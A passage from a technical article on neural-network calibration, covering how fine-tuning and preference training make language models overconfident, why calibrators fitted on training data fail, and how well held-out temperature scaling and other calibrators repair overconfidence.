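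However, architecture doesn't prevent training from making a network miscalibrated. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100 with log loss and no weight decay. It reached 87.6 percent accuracy with an ECE of 9.6 percent, about 77 percent of its limit, the 12.4 percent test error.

Language models also learn with log loss, by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. During pre-training, the first stage of training, they typically see most of their text once or a few times. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI described a model that was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training but less so after training on human feedback. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) credit OpenAI's report with first observing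 this effect.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* extended the comparison to open-ended questions, with more than 650 evaluations of models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 50 times. The experimenters grouped the answers by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all pre-trained models were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, and larger models were no better calibrated than small ones. The pre-trained models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step before answering grade-school mathematics problems. Their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the 50.

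The paper attributes the good calibration to developers stopping pre-training before the test loss rises, not to their making a single pass over the data. The two explanations overlap, because test loss is unlikely to rise while the model is still training on new data. Comparing finished models can't distinguish between them.

### Fine-tuning on a small dataset

Fine-tuning trains a pre-trained model further on a smaller dataset for a particular task, which brings back the conditions for overfitting. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, and Xie and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure the effect on calibration. The table compares the ECE after ordinary fine-tuning with the test error.

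| Study | Model | Dataset | Training examples | Test error (%) | ECE (%) | ECE as share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama3-8B | OpenBookQA | 4,452 | 15.2 | 11.2 | 74% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama3-8B | ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 18.6 | 16.5 | 89% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama3-8B | Winogrande (small) | 580 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 93% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama3-8B | BoolQ | 8,427 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 96% |
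| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 8.5 | 8.1 | 95% |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | ARC-Easy | 2,251 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 90% |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | SciQ | 11,679 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 98% |

Most of these models are as close to the limit as the CIFAR-10 networks of 2020 were. Qwen3-8B-Base has a low ECE on SciQ, a set of science questions, only because it makes few mistakes, and it makes most of those with near-total confidence.

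The Llama model in the table had already gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, so some of its overconfidence may predate the fine-tuning. But Xie and colleagues found that calibration also worsened during fine-tuning. On SciQ, the ECE of Llama3-8B rose from 2.8 percent at an early step to 6.3 percent later, while its accuracy rose only from 93.0 to 93.4 percent. For Qwen3-8B-Base, ECE rose from 2.4 to 3.1 percent and accuracy from 95.3 to 96.7 percent. Guo and colleagues saw the same pattern in image classifiers.

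These results don't isolate the effect of repeated passes, because the amount of training and the number of repetitions rise together. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports measurements after each of ten passes over a fine-tuning set. The prediction rejection ratio, which reflects how well confidence scores separate good outputs from bad ones, fell by as much as 0.290 from one pass to the next. That drop doesn't directly show a change in overconfidence.

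Fine-tuning can also affect the confidence a model states in its output. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), models gave a confidence from 0 to 100 for their answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In one setting, standard fine-tuning raised the Brier score by 14.7 points. Part of that increase may come from more wrong answers, since the Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration.

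These are all small open models, and the newest, Qwen3, dates from 2025. They show that recent models can become overconfident during fine-tuning, but they are a poor guide to the calibration of the largest commercial models of 2026.

### Examples the model already knew

Wang and colleagues investigated a separate cause, the overlap between the fine-tuning data and what the model already knows. They classified a question as known if the model could answer it before fine-tuning. They built six training sets of equal size from OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, with the share of known questions ranging from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 20.

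The more known questions the set contained, the worse calibrated Llama3-8B became. Even a 20 percent share made calibration worse than including none. The pattern also appeared in three other models, with up to 13 billion parameters, and on test questions from other datasets.

When all the training questions were known, test accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps but confidence kept rising. Average confidence eventually exceeded 85 percent on both wrong and right answers. With unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together.

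When a model already knows the answer to a training question, the right answer usually has the highest logit from the start, so training lowers the loss mainly by raising the model's confidence. An image classifier trained from scratch reaches this stage only after it has learned its training labels. Training a model only on questions it can already answer can therefore make it overconfident even without repeating examples, because it makes few mistakes that would lower its confidence.

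However, the experiment exaggerates the danger for ordinary datasets. Wang and colleagues selected the training questions by whether the model could answer them, but didn't select the test questions that way. An ordinary training set drawn from the same source as the test set has about the same mix of known and unknown questions, so the first pass through it would also include questions the model gets wrong. This may be why removing known questions from ordinary datasets didn't reliably help. Removing 25 percent of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA.

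### Training on preferences and rewards

After pre-training a language model and fine-tuning it on example answers with log loss (supervised fine-tuning), developers often train it on human preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people are likely to prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. A related method rewards answers that a program verifies as correct, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

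These methods can cause overconfidence even with unlimited data. Suppose answer A is right 70 percent of the time and answer B the other 30 percent, and the model gives A with probability q. If each right answer earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is highest at q = 1. Log loss would be lowest at q = 0.7. The reward makes the model choose the better answer every time, which is good for accuracy but destroys the information in its probabilities.

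Preference training has a similar effect, although it usually penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. In the standard theory, a parameter β sets the strength of this penalty. If 60 percent of people prefer A to B, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the ideal model multiplies its original odds of giving A over B by 1.5 to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1 this factor is about 58, so a modest preference becomes a near-certain choice. Xiao and colleagues call the excessive concentration on preferred answers "preference collapse" and argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model strongly favours one option whether or not it is right.

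The best evidence that the objective matters comes from comparisons that hold the data fixed. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The preferred answers for DPO were the labels used in supervised fine-tuning, and for classification tasks the rejected answers were randomly chosen wrong labels. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidences, while the other two methods made calibration worse. The DPO pairs contained no human preferences, so human taste can't explain the worse calibration here.

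*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a similar contrast for Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did, but left the models overconfident. Supervised fine-tuning calibrated them much better, even on data from a different distribution. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows Mistral and Llama models through successive stages of training and reports that preference training and reinforcement learning increased the number of confident errors by up to 13.7 times.

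Some of the measured overconfidence may come from the chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, so the effects of the format and the training are hard to separate. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), such models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it.

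Xiao and colleagues measured four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters after preference training and found ECEs between 14 and 20 percent. They had chosen these models for their poor calibration. The official Llama-3.1-8B was reasonably well calibrated in their tests, so these figures are not typical of all such models.

They then fine-tuned the four models with log loss for five passes over 3,000 multiple-choice questions, which lowered the ECE to between 2 and 7 percent on new questions from the same sources. Fine-tuning caused overconfidence in other studies, but this fine-tuning was light, and the accuracy of the Llama-based model rose only from 62 to 64 percent. When Xiao and colleagues also trained that model to predict the text of the questions, its accuracy rose to 83 percent and its ECE was 9 percent, even with an added penalty on miscalibration. Without the penalty, accuracy reached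 about 90 percent but calibration was poor.

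## Can the calibrator be fitted on the training data?

Fitting the calibrator on the training data avoids holding out labelled data for calibration, but it fails when the network has fitted every training label. Temperature scaling then makes an overconfident network even more confident, and histogram binning raises its confidence to 100%. If the network still makes mistakes on its training data, the calibrator can use them to correct some of the overconfidence, but usually not enough.

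### Temperature scaling on fully fitted labels

Suppose a trained network gives the true class the highest logit on every training example. For an example with true class y, let g_k = z_y − z_k be the amount by which the true class's logit exceeds that of another class k. Every g_k is positive. With temperature T, the log loss on this example is

loss(T) = ln(1 + Σ_{k≠y} exp(−g_k / T)).

Lowering T raises every g_k / T, which shrinks every exponential and lowers the loss. The loss approaches 0 as T does. This is true of every training example and therefore of their average, so no positive T minimizes the training loss.

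Lowering T has the same effect as enlarging the logits, so the loss on new examples that the network gets wrong grows without limit.

The earlier two-class network shows both effects. It classifies every training example and 95 percent of new ones correctly, and it assigns a confidence of 0.999 to each prediction.

| T | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.35 | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.199 | 0.000 |
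| 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.346 | 0.049 |
| 0.5 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 0.691 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 1 − 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | 3.45 | 0.050 |

The right temperature is 2.35, but the training loss is lowest at the bottom of the table. With 32-bit numbers, rounding makes the computed training loss exactly zero here once T falls to about 0.43. The fitted temperature then depends on where the fitting software starts and when it stops, not on how overconfident the network is. Setting a lower limit on T doesn't help, because the fit would end up at the limit.

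Vector scaling and matrix scaling include temperature scaling as a special case, so they can reduce the training loss to zero in the same way. Platt scaling can too, by making its multiplier very large.

### A few training mistakes are not enough

If even one training example is misclassified, its loss grows without limit as T goes to 0, so the average training loss has its minimum at some positive T. This T can still be far too low.

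Suppose the two-class network gets 99.5 percent of its training examples right instead of all of them, again with a confidence of 0.999 in each prediction. The training loss is lowest when the confidence equals the training accuracy, 0.995, which requires a T of about 1.3. This lowers the test loss from 0.346 to 0.270, but the network is still overconfident on new data by 4.5 percentage points. Fitting on the training data would give the right temperature, 2.35, only if the training accuracy were 95 percent, the same as on new data.

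So in this example, the overconfidence that remains after correction equals the gap between training and test accuracy. This gap is widest in overfitted networks, which need correction most.

### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning, like temperature scaling, needs some wrong predictions in the data it is fitted on. If it bins the training predictions by top-class confidence and the network has fitted every label, the share of correct predictions is 1 in every non-empty bin. The two-class network's corrected confidence is therefore 1 for every new input, and its ECE is 0.05. Its log loss is infinite, because the true class gets a probability of zero whenever the network is wrong.

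Many bins may also be empty. If all the training confidences are above 0.99, the calibrator has no data for new inputs with a confidence of 0.7, which the network is more likely to get wrong. Giving each bin the same number of training examples avoids empty bins, but the edges between bins are then all above 0.99, so every less confident input falls into the lowest bin.

Isotonic regression works no better when fitted on the training data. In a two-class problem, a network that classifies every training example correctly gives the positive class a probability below 0.5 for every negative example and above 0.5 for every positive one. Isotonic regression then fits a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 between the two groups.

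A theorem about histogram binning can make the training data look like the better choice. Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014), in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, proved that with N examples in B bins of equal size, the largest calibration error in any bin is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

√( 2B ln(2B/δ) / N ).

For ten bins and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.35 with 1,000 examples and 0.035 with 100,000. Since the training set is usually much larger than any calibration set, fitting the calibrator on it would seem to give a much smaller error.

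But the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the share of positive cases in a sample is likely to stray from the true share when the cases are independent. Given a fixed classifier, new examples are independent, but training examples aren't, because training has adjusted the network's outputs to match their labels. In the two-class example, the network classifies 100 percent of the training data and 95 percent of new data correctly, and a larger N doesn't narrow this difference if the network still fits every label. With 100,000 training examples, the error of 0.05 would exceed the supposed bound of 0.035.

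Older, simpler models were less exposed to this problem because many of them can't memorise their training data. In one experiment, Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues used a linear support vector machine to classify simulated data that no straight line can separate, and its accuracy was 48 percent. A model like this also makes mistakes on its training examples, so a calibrator fitted on those examples can learn from the mistakes.

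### Regression networks that stopped early

In *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023) directly compared calibrators fitted on the training data with calibrators fitted on separate calibration data, for neural networks that did not fit their training data perfectly. They used 57 tabular datasets with between 135 and 50,000 examples.

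Their networks predict a probability distribution for a number, such as a house price. Such a network is calibrated if the true value falls below the predicted 90 percent quantile in 90 percent of cases, and likewise for every other quantile. One calibrator they used, quantile recalibration, relabels each quantile with the percentage of true values that fall below it. If only 80 percent fall below the predicted 90 percent quantile, it becomes the 80 percent quantile.

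This method would also fail if the network fitted the training data perfectly. If every training value lay exactly at the median of its predicted distribution, the calibrator would shrink each distribution to a single point at its median.

Dheur and Ben Taieb's networks were unlikely to get that far. They had three hidden layers of 100 units and used dropout, which switches off random units during training. Training ended when the loss on a validation set stopped improving.

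The usual arrangement used 65 percent of the data for training and 15 percent for calibration. The alternative used the combined 80 percent for both training and calibration. Each arrangement kept 10 percent for validation and 10 percent for testing.

For networks trained with log loss, two versions of quantile recalibration gave significantly better calibration when fitted on the calibration set than on the training data. For networks that predict the quantiles directly, a calibrator that shifts each quantile by an amount learned from past errors also tended to do better when fitted on separate data.

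When the calibrator was fitted on the training data, log loss and a second proper score for predicted distributions were slightly better, though not significantly. The predicted distributions were also significantly narrower. Dheur and Ben Taieb suggest that this may be because the networks had more training data. Another possible cause is that errors are smaller on training examples than on new ones, which would lead the calibrator to make the distributions too narrow. The poorer calibration fits this second explanation.

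Even so, fitting calibrators on the training data tended to give better calibration than adding a miscalibration penalty to the training loss. Reusing the training data is therefore a reasonable fallback for small networks trained with early stopping when there is no data to spare for a calibration set. The result doesn't carry over to large classifiers trained to near-zero loss.

### How much memorisation can reuse tolerate?

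Futami and Fujisawa proved a bound that covers both extremes, for two-class problems and histogram binning with equal numbers of training examples in each bin. If the calibrator is fitted on the same n examples as the network, its expected calibration error on new data is at most

2 √( 2(fCMI + B ln 2) / n ),

where B is the number of bins and fCMI measures how much the network's predictions reveal about which examples it trained on.

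fCMI measures how much an observer can learn from a network's predictions about which examples it was trained on. The definition starts with 2n labelled examples arranged in n pairs. A coin toss for each pair decides which of the two goes into the training set. After training, the observer, who knows all the examples, sees the network's predictions for them and tries to work out how each coin fell. If the network behaves the same on examples it has trained on and examples it hasn't, the observer learns nothing from the predictions and fCMI is zero. If it is much more confident on the examples it trained on, the observer can recover most of the tosses.

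At worst, the predictions reveal every toss, and fCMI is n ln 2. The bound is then above 2.35 for a training set of any size, which makes the bound useless because a calibration error can't exceed 1. If the predictions reveal nothing about the tosses, the bound is 0.087 with 20,000 training examples and 27 bins.

Keeping the bound below 0.1 in the same case requires an fCMI of at most 6.3, which is the information in about nine coin tosses out of 20,000. The true calibration error may be well below the bound, so reusing the training data can still work when fCMI is higher, but the theorem then offers little assurance.

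Futami and Fujisawa note that fCMI grows only like ln n for some smooth models with a fixed number of parameters. But in that result fCMI is also proportional to the number of parameters, and deep networks often have more parameters than training examples. Futami and Fujisawa also mention training methods that limit how much any single example can affect the trained model, such as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to each weight update.

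They compared reusing the training data with using a separate calibration set of 100 examples. One task was to tell handwritten 4s from 9s in the MNIST dataset, using a small convolutional network. The other was to tell dogs from everything else in CIFAR-10, using a 50-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet. They report the mean and standard deviation of the ECE gap, which is the difference between the ECE on the test data and the ECE on the data used to fit the calibrator.

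| Task | Training examples | Optimizer | Gap with 100 separate examples | Gap with reused training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4,000 | Adam | 0.0085 ± 0.0016 | 0.0058 ± 0.0026 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4,000 | SGLD | 0.0101 ± 0.0025 | 0.0072 ± 0.0007 |
| CIFAR-10, dog or not | 20,000 | SGD with momentum | 0.0139 ± 0.0010 | 0.0197 ± 0.0044 |
| CIFAR-10, dog or not | 20,000 | SGLD | 0.0109 ± 0.0012 | 0.0089 ± 0.0006 |

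Reusing the training data gave the smaller gap in three of the four comparisons. It did worse with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on CIFAR-10, the case closest to how practitioners train image classifiers.

The comparison also puts the separate calibration set at a disadvantage. Futami and Fujisawa set the number of bins to the cube root of the number of training examples, rounded down, which gives 15 bins for MNIST and 27 for CIFAR-10. The separate set has only 100 examples, so each bin gets about seven on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10. This raises their theoretical bounds for the separate set to 0.85 on MNIST and 1.46 on CIFAR-10. If the number of bins were instead the cube root of 100, rounded down to four, the same formula would give 0.32. With 1,000 separate examples and ten bins, it would give 0.139, slightly lower than the 0.144 they report for reusing the training data on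 MNIST.

Their bounds for reuse, 0.144 on MNIST and 0.087 on CIFAR-10, are almost exactly what the formula gives when the information term, which is meant to detect memorisation, is zero. That term therefore contributed almost nothing, even where reuse did worse. They computed these bounds with a tighter version of the theorem and estimated its information terms from only a few training runs. For CIFAR-10, they used two samples of the data with five random splits each. An estimate from so few runs could hardly have been large.

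The small gaps are also weak evidence that reuse works. Histogram binning has an ECE of zero on the data used to fit it, so the gap should be close to the test ECE. On an easy task, the test ECE can be small even when the calibrator has failed. For example, if a network misclassifies only 0.6 percent of new 4s and 9s, a calibrator that assigns 100 percent confidence to every prediction has an ECE of 0.006, about the same as the gap for reuse with Adam.

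A companion paper, *PAC-Bayes Analysis for Recalibration in Classification* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2024), bounds the gap between training and test ECE for a network without a calibrator. The bound grows with the distance between the distribution of the trained weights and one chosen before seeing the data, so it too gives little assurance for a network that has adapted closely to its training set. Fujisawa and Futami fit their calibrators on a separate set.

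### Training the calibrator together with the network

All the methods so far freeze the network before fitting the calibrator. Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, train the two together instead. They attach the calibrator to the end of the network and use the same training batches and the same log loss for both, but give the calibrator a lower learning rate. In each step,

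calibrator parameters ← calibrator parameters − λ_c × gradient,

network weights ← network weights − λ_f × gradient, with λ_c < λ_f.

The method (COG) works with temperature scaling, matrix scaling and other calibrators. The simplest version, COG-FC, uses the network's own last layer as the calibrator, so it adds no parameters. It changes ordinary training only by making the last layer learn more slowly, by a factor of 100 for CIFAR-100.

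Kalampalikis and colleagues describe this as a game with the calibrator as leader and the network as a follower that adapts faster. They acknowledge that their simple updates don't guarantee an optimal solution. The proof about T also shows that the training loss alone can't explain any improvement in calibration. In COG-FC, the loss is the same function of the same weights as in ordinary training, and it still falls towards zero as the logits grow if the network can fit every label. Any improvement must therefore come from the path the weights take during training and the point where training stops. A slow last layer may help by limiting how fast the logits grow.

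COG needs no separate data to fit the calibrator's parameters, but it did use held-out labels in these experiments. Kalampalikis and colleagues chose its two learning rates by the log loss on a validation set and, for every method, kept the version of the network with the lowest Brier score on that set. The validation set took 20 percent of the original training data for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and 5 percent for CIFAR-100. The ordinary calibrators were fitted on this same set, so COG had no more training data than they did.

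The table gives the test log loss of a 101-layer ResNet, averaged over five runs.

| Calibrator | Data used to fit it | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.32 | 0.64 | 2.98 |
| Temperature scaling | validation set | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.78 |
| Temperature scaling (COG) | training set | 0.16 | 0.40 | 1.30 |
| Matrix scaling | validation set | 0.16 | 0.28 | 19.10 |
| Matrix scaling (COG) | training set | 0.16 | 0.41 | 1.93 |
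| Last layer (COG-FC) | training set | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1.08 |

COG-FC matched or beat held-out temperature scaling on all three datasets, by a wide margin on CIFAR-100. Part of that margin comes from better classification, since COG-FC also raised accuracy from 65.0 to 70.5 percent. But calibration improved too, with an ECE on CIFAR-100 of 8.0 percent, compared with 18.9 percent for held-out temperature scaling and 26.6 percent without a calibrator.

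The 18.9 percent is surprisingly high. Temperature scaling fits only one number, and the validation set contained 2,500 images, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain it. The fitting may have stopped before it reached the best temperature, in which case the comparison makes COG look better than it is.

The learning rates may also have favoured COG. Kalampalikis and colleagues tuned them for COG but used a preset rate of 0.0001 for the ordinary network. They also cut the rate tenfold every ten epochs in the COG runs, a schedule they don't describe for the ordinary network. After 40 of the 300 epochs, the rate was a ten-thousandth of its starting value, so the weights had almost stopped changing. Since overconfidence grows late in training, stopping this early could improve calibration by itself. Training the ordinary network on the same schedule would show how much of the benefit comes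 from the slow calibrator.

Held-out calibrators did better in several of the comparisons. On CIFAR-10, matrix scaling fitted on 10,000 validation images had a much lower log loss than any version of COG, and an ECE of 0.7 percent against 5.3 percent for COG-FC. On SVHN, it had the same log loss as COG-FC and a lower ECE, 0.7 percent against 1.2 percent. It failed badly on CIFAR-100, where it had 10,100 parameters to fit on 2,500 images and didn't converge.

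With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the COG versions of temperature and matrix scaling did no better than the uncorrected network, with a log loss of 0.81. The same two calibrators reached 0.76 and 0.74 when fitted on the validation set. COG-FC did improve on the uncorrected network, reaching 0.76. For a network that predicts 40 yes-or-no attributes of celebrity faces, held-out temperature scaling also gave a lower calibration error than COG-FC or the COG version of temperature scaling, although both COG methods were more accurate.

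COG can also reduce accuracy. With a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, COG-FC lowered it from 91.3 to 88.9 percent. Held-out temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged.

### Synthetic calibration examples

Another way to keep all the real data for training is to fit the calibrator on artificial examples. A generative model could produce new labelled images, or a program could alter or blend existing ones. The network has not trained on these exact images, so it will get some of them wrong, and the fitted T no longer shrinks toward zero.

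The calibrator then learns how often the network is right on synthetic images, which may differ from how often it is right on real ones. Suppose the two-class network is right on 95 percent of new real images but only 90 percent of synthetic ones, because some look odd or have the wrong label. Temperature scaling would set its confidence to 0.90, leaving it underconfident by 5 percentage points on real images. If the generative model learned from the same training images and produces close copies of them, the network might be right on 99 percent of the synthetic images. Temperature scaling would then set its confidence to 0.99, leaving it still overconfident by 4 points.

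A larger synthetic set doesn't reduce either error, because both come from the difference between synthetic and real images. Measuring that difference requires real labelled examples that the network hasn't trained on. Out-of-fold predictions meet this requirement without permanently removing any data from training, but they come from several different networks.

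## How much of the overconfidence does a separate calibration set repair?

A separate calibration set usually repairs most of the overconfidence of an overfitted image classifier. Temperature scaling typically lowers the ECE from between 5 and 20 percent to 1 or 2 percent. The gain is much smaller on tabular data. Training methods that restrain confidence also lower the ECE, but they seldom do better than an ordinary network with a fitted calibrator.

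### Why the degree of overfitting doesn't matter

Once training ends, the network is a fixed function from inputs to logits. The calibration examples were not used to choose that function, so their logits and labels come from the same distribution as those of the inputs it will receive in use. For any given T, the average log loss on the calibration set is therefore an unbiased estimate of the log loss on new data, even if the network memorised every training label. Fitting T is an ordinary estimation problem with one unknown and, usually, thousands of independent observations, however many weights the network has.

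The computation is easy too, because the log loss is convex in 1/T, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. In their 2025 paper on early stopping, Berta and colleagues find the best value by repeatedly halving an interval. They report that common implementations, which use a different search method, sometimes gave worse results because of how they chose their step size.

The earlier two-class network, which gives every prediction a confidence of 0.999, is right on 95 percent of calibration examples, just as it is on other new examples. The held-out loss is therefore lowest at a confidence of 0.95, which corresponds to a logit gap of 2.94. The network's own gap is 6.91, so the fit gives T = 6.91/2.94 = 2.35, the temperature that the training data could not identify. (A real calibration set gives a slightly different T because the share of correct predictions varies from sample to sample.)

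If training had continued until the network's confidence was 0.999999, the logit gap would be 13.82 and the fitted T would be 4.69, but the corrected confidence would still be 0.95. The correction completely removes the effect of overfitting that only enlarges the logits.

Rahimi, Mensink and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this argument in *Post-hoc Calibration of Neural Networks by g-Layers*. An older theorem shows that a network is calibrated if it has the lowest expected log loss of all possible functions of the input, but no real training run reaches that minimum. Rahimi and colleagues showed that it is enough to reach the lowest loss among functions of the network's outputs, because correcting any miscalibrated outputs would lower the loss further. This search is far smaller. For CIFAR-10, these functions take ten logits as input instead of the 3,072 numbers in an image.

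The theorem assumes that the calibration data match the data in use. It also assumes a perfect search over all functions of the outputs, which no finite calibration set allows. Rahimi and colleagues approximated this search by training a few small extra layers on the held-out logits. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, two extra layers lowered the calibration error, measured without bins, from 21.2 to 0.2 percent, while temperature scaling alone lowered it to 0.3 percent. For a ResNet-110, the error fell from 18.5 percent to 0.5 percent with the best number of layers and to 1.5 percent with temperature scaling. Temperature scaling therefore removed over 90 percent of the ResNet's error by fitting a single number.

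### When one temperature is enough

In the two-class example, temperature scaling is exact only because every prediction has the same confidence. Suppose instead a network assigns a confidence of 0.999 to half of new inputs and is right on 99 percent of them, and assigns 0.99 to the other half and is right on 80 percent. A T of 1.50 would correct the first half, and a T of 3.31 would correct the second. Fitting one T to both gives 2.44, which lowers the confidences to 0.944, too low for the first half, and 0.868, too high for the second. The ECE falls only from 0.10 to 0.06. More calibration data wouldn't help, but a calibrator with a second parameter could fit both halves.

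Berta and colleagues identified a case in which one temperature removes all the calibration error. They assume two equally common classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with opposite means, μ and −μ, and the same covariance Σ. The true class probabilities then follow a logistic model with weights w* = 2Σ⁻¹μ. The classifier is also a logistic model, with weights w that need only point at least partly in the direction of w*. Its behaviour depends on two quantities:

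confidence level: ‖w‖_Σ = √(wᵀΣw)

expertise level: a = wᵀΣw* / ‖w‖_Σ

The confidence level measures the size of the logits. The expertise level measures how well the direction of w matches that of w*, and it determines the error rate, Φ(−a/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Berta and colleagues proved that the classifier is calibrated when the two levels are equal, so the right temperature is

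T = ‖w‖_Σ / a.

The refinement error depends only on the expertise level a, which doesn't change when all the weights are divided by the same number, so temperature scaling doesn't change the refinement error. For example, a classifier that is right on 95 percent of new inputs has an expertise level of 3.29. If training has raised its confidence level to 6.58, a temperature of 2 removes all the calibration error.

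The proof works because the classifier's logit z is Gaussian within each class, with means m and −m and a common variance v. The true log-odds of the positive class given z are then 2mz/v, which is z multiplied by the constant 1/T. The same reasoning applies to a deep network if its logits have this distribution.

It also shows what to add when they don't. If one class is more common, or the means are not opposite, the log-odds gain a constant, which the offset in Platt scaling can represent. If the two variances differ, the log-odds gain a term in z², which is the basis of quadratic scaling, a three-parameter calibrator. With more than two classes, a similar analysis leads to matrix scaling.

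Overfitting can worsen both the direction and the length of the weights. A calibrator corrects for the length, but a worse direction lowers the expertise level and raises the refinement error, which no calibrator can reduce.

### The peak at the interpolation threshold

Theory can also describe how calibration changes as a model grows from too small to fit its training labels to more than large enough. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, did this for a random features model, a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights and whose last layer is trained by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels are so noisy that even a predictor that used the true probabilities would be wrong a third of the time. Clarté and colleagues fixed the number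 of training examples at twice the input dimension and varied the number of features.

With almost no regularization penalty, test error rises to a peak and then falls as features are added, a pattern known as double descent. Both test error and overconfidence peak at the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough features to fit every training label. At that threshold, among inputs to which the model gives a probability of 0.75, the true frequency is only 0.5.

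Clarté and colleagues found that choosing the penalty that minimises the test error removes the peak in the error but not the peak in overconfidence. Adding temperature scaling removes the peak in overconfidence too, leaving a calibration gap of around 0.1 percentage points at the 0.75 confidence level. The combination was very well calibrated and had the lowest test error of the practical methods they compared. They show the effect of temperature scaling for penalties tuned to the test error or the test loss, but not for the nearly unpenalised model, which was the most overconfident.

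Even after temperature scaling, an ideal classifier would give different probabilities to inputs that share the same corrected confidence, and these probabilities differ more near the threshold. Scaling makes the confidence right on average over these inputs, not for each of them. The model also omits an important property of deep networks, that they learn their features from the data.

### Guo and colleagues' measurements in 2017

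Measurements on real networks agree with the theory that fitting one number can correct most of the overconfidence. Guo and colleagues used held-out data to fit calibrators for image and text networks. The table gives some of their test ECEs in percent. Its only text models are deep averaging networks, which classify an article from the average of its word vectors.

| Dataset | Network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Matrix scaling |
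|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 2.66 | 25.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-40 | 10.37 | 1.18 | 2.68 | 21.87 |
| Birds | ResNet-50 | 9.19 | 1.85 | 4.34 | 21.13 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 4.36 | did not converge |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 20 Newsgroups | deep averaging | 8.02 | 4.11 | 3.60 | 9.10 |
| Reuters news | deep averaging | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.75 | 1.58 |

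Temperature scaling removed 92 percent of the ECE for the CIFAR-100 ResNet, but only about half for 20 Newsgroups. It did not reduce the ECE on Reuters, which was already low. Some of the remaining ECE is probably estimation noise.

Vector scaling fits a separate multiplier for each class, but the fitted multipliers were almost equal, so it did about as well as temperature scaling. Matrix scaling made calibration worse on the datasets with 100 or more classes. On CIFAR-100, it fitted 10,100 parameters to 5,000 images and overfitted the calibration set.

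In a comparison by Kalampalikis and colleagues, held-out temperature scaling left an ECE of 18.9 percent on CIFAR-100. Guo and colleagues got between 1 and 2.4 percent on the same dataset with five networks, so the higher figure looks more like a problem with the fitting than a limit of held-out calibration.

### The CalArena benchmark

In May 2026, Berta and colleagues published a much broader comparison, the CalArena benchmark. Each of its 1,791 experiments pairs a trained model with a dataset. The models range from logistic regression and boosted trees to vision transformers and tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained for use on many different tables. The benchmark fits each calibrator to the model's predictions on a validation set and scores it by how much it lowers the Brier score on a test set.

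A method's win rate is the share of competing methods it beats, averaged over the experiments. The uncorrected model counts as one of the methods.

| Experiments | Number | Win rate, uncorrected | Best calibrators | Win rate, best | Drop in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision, many classes | 20 | below 0.2 | structured matrix scaling | about 0.95 | 0.052 |
| Vision, two classes | 13 | below 0.2 | Platt scaling | above 0.8 | 0.034 |
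| Older tabular models, many classes | 520 | below 0.5 | structured matrix scaling | about 0.7 | 0.006 |
| Newer tabular models, two classes | 314 | below 0.5 | quadratic, beta, spline | above 0.7 | 0.002 to 0.003 |
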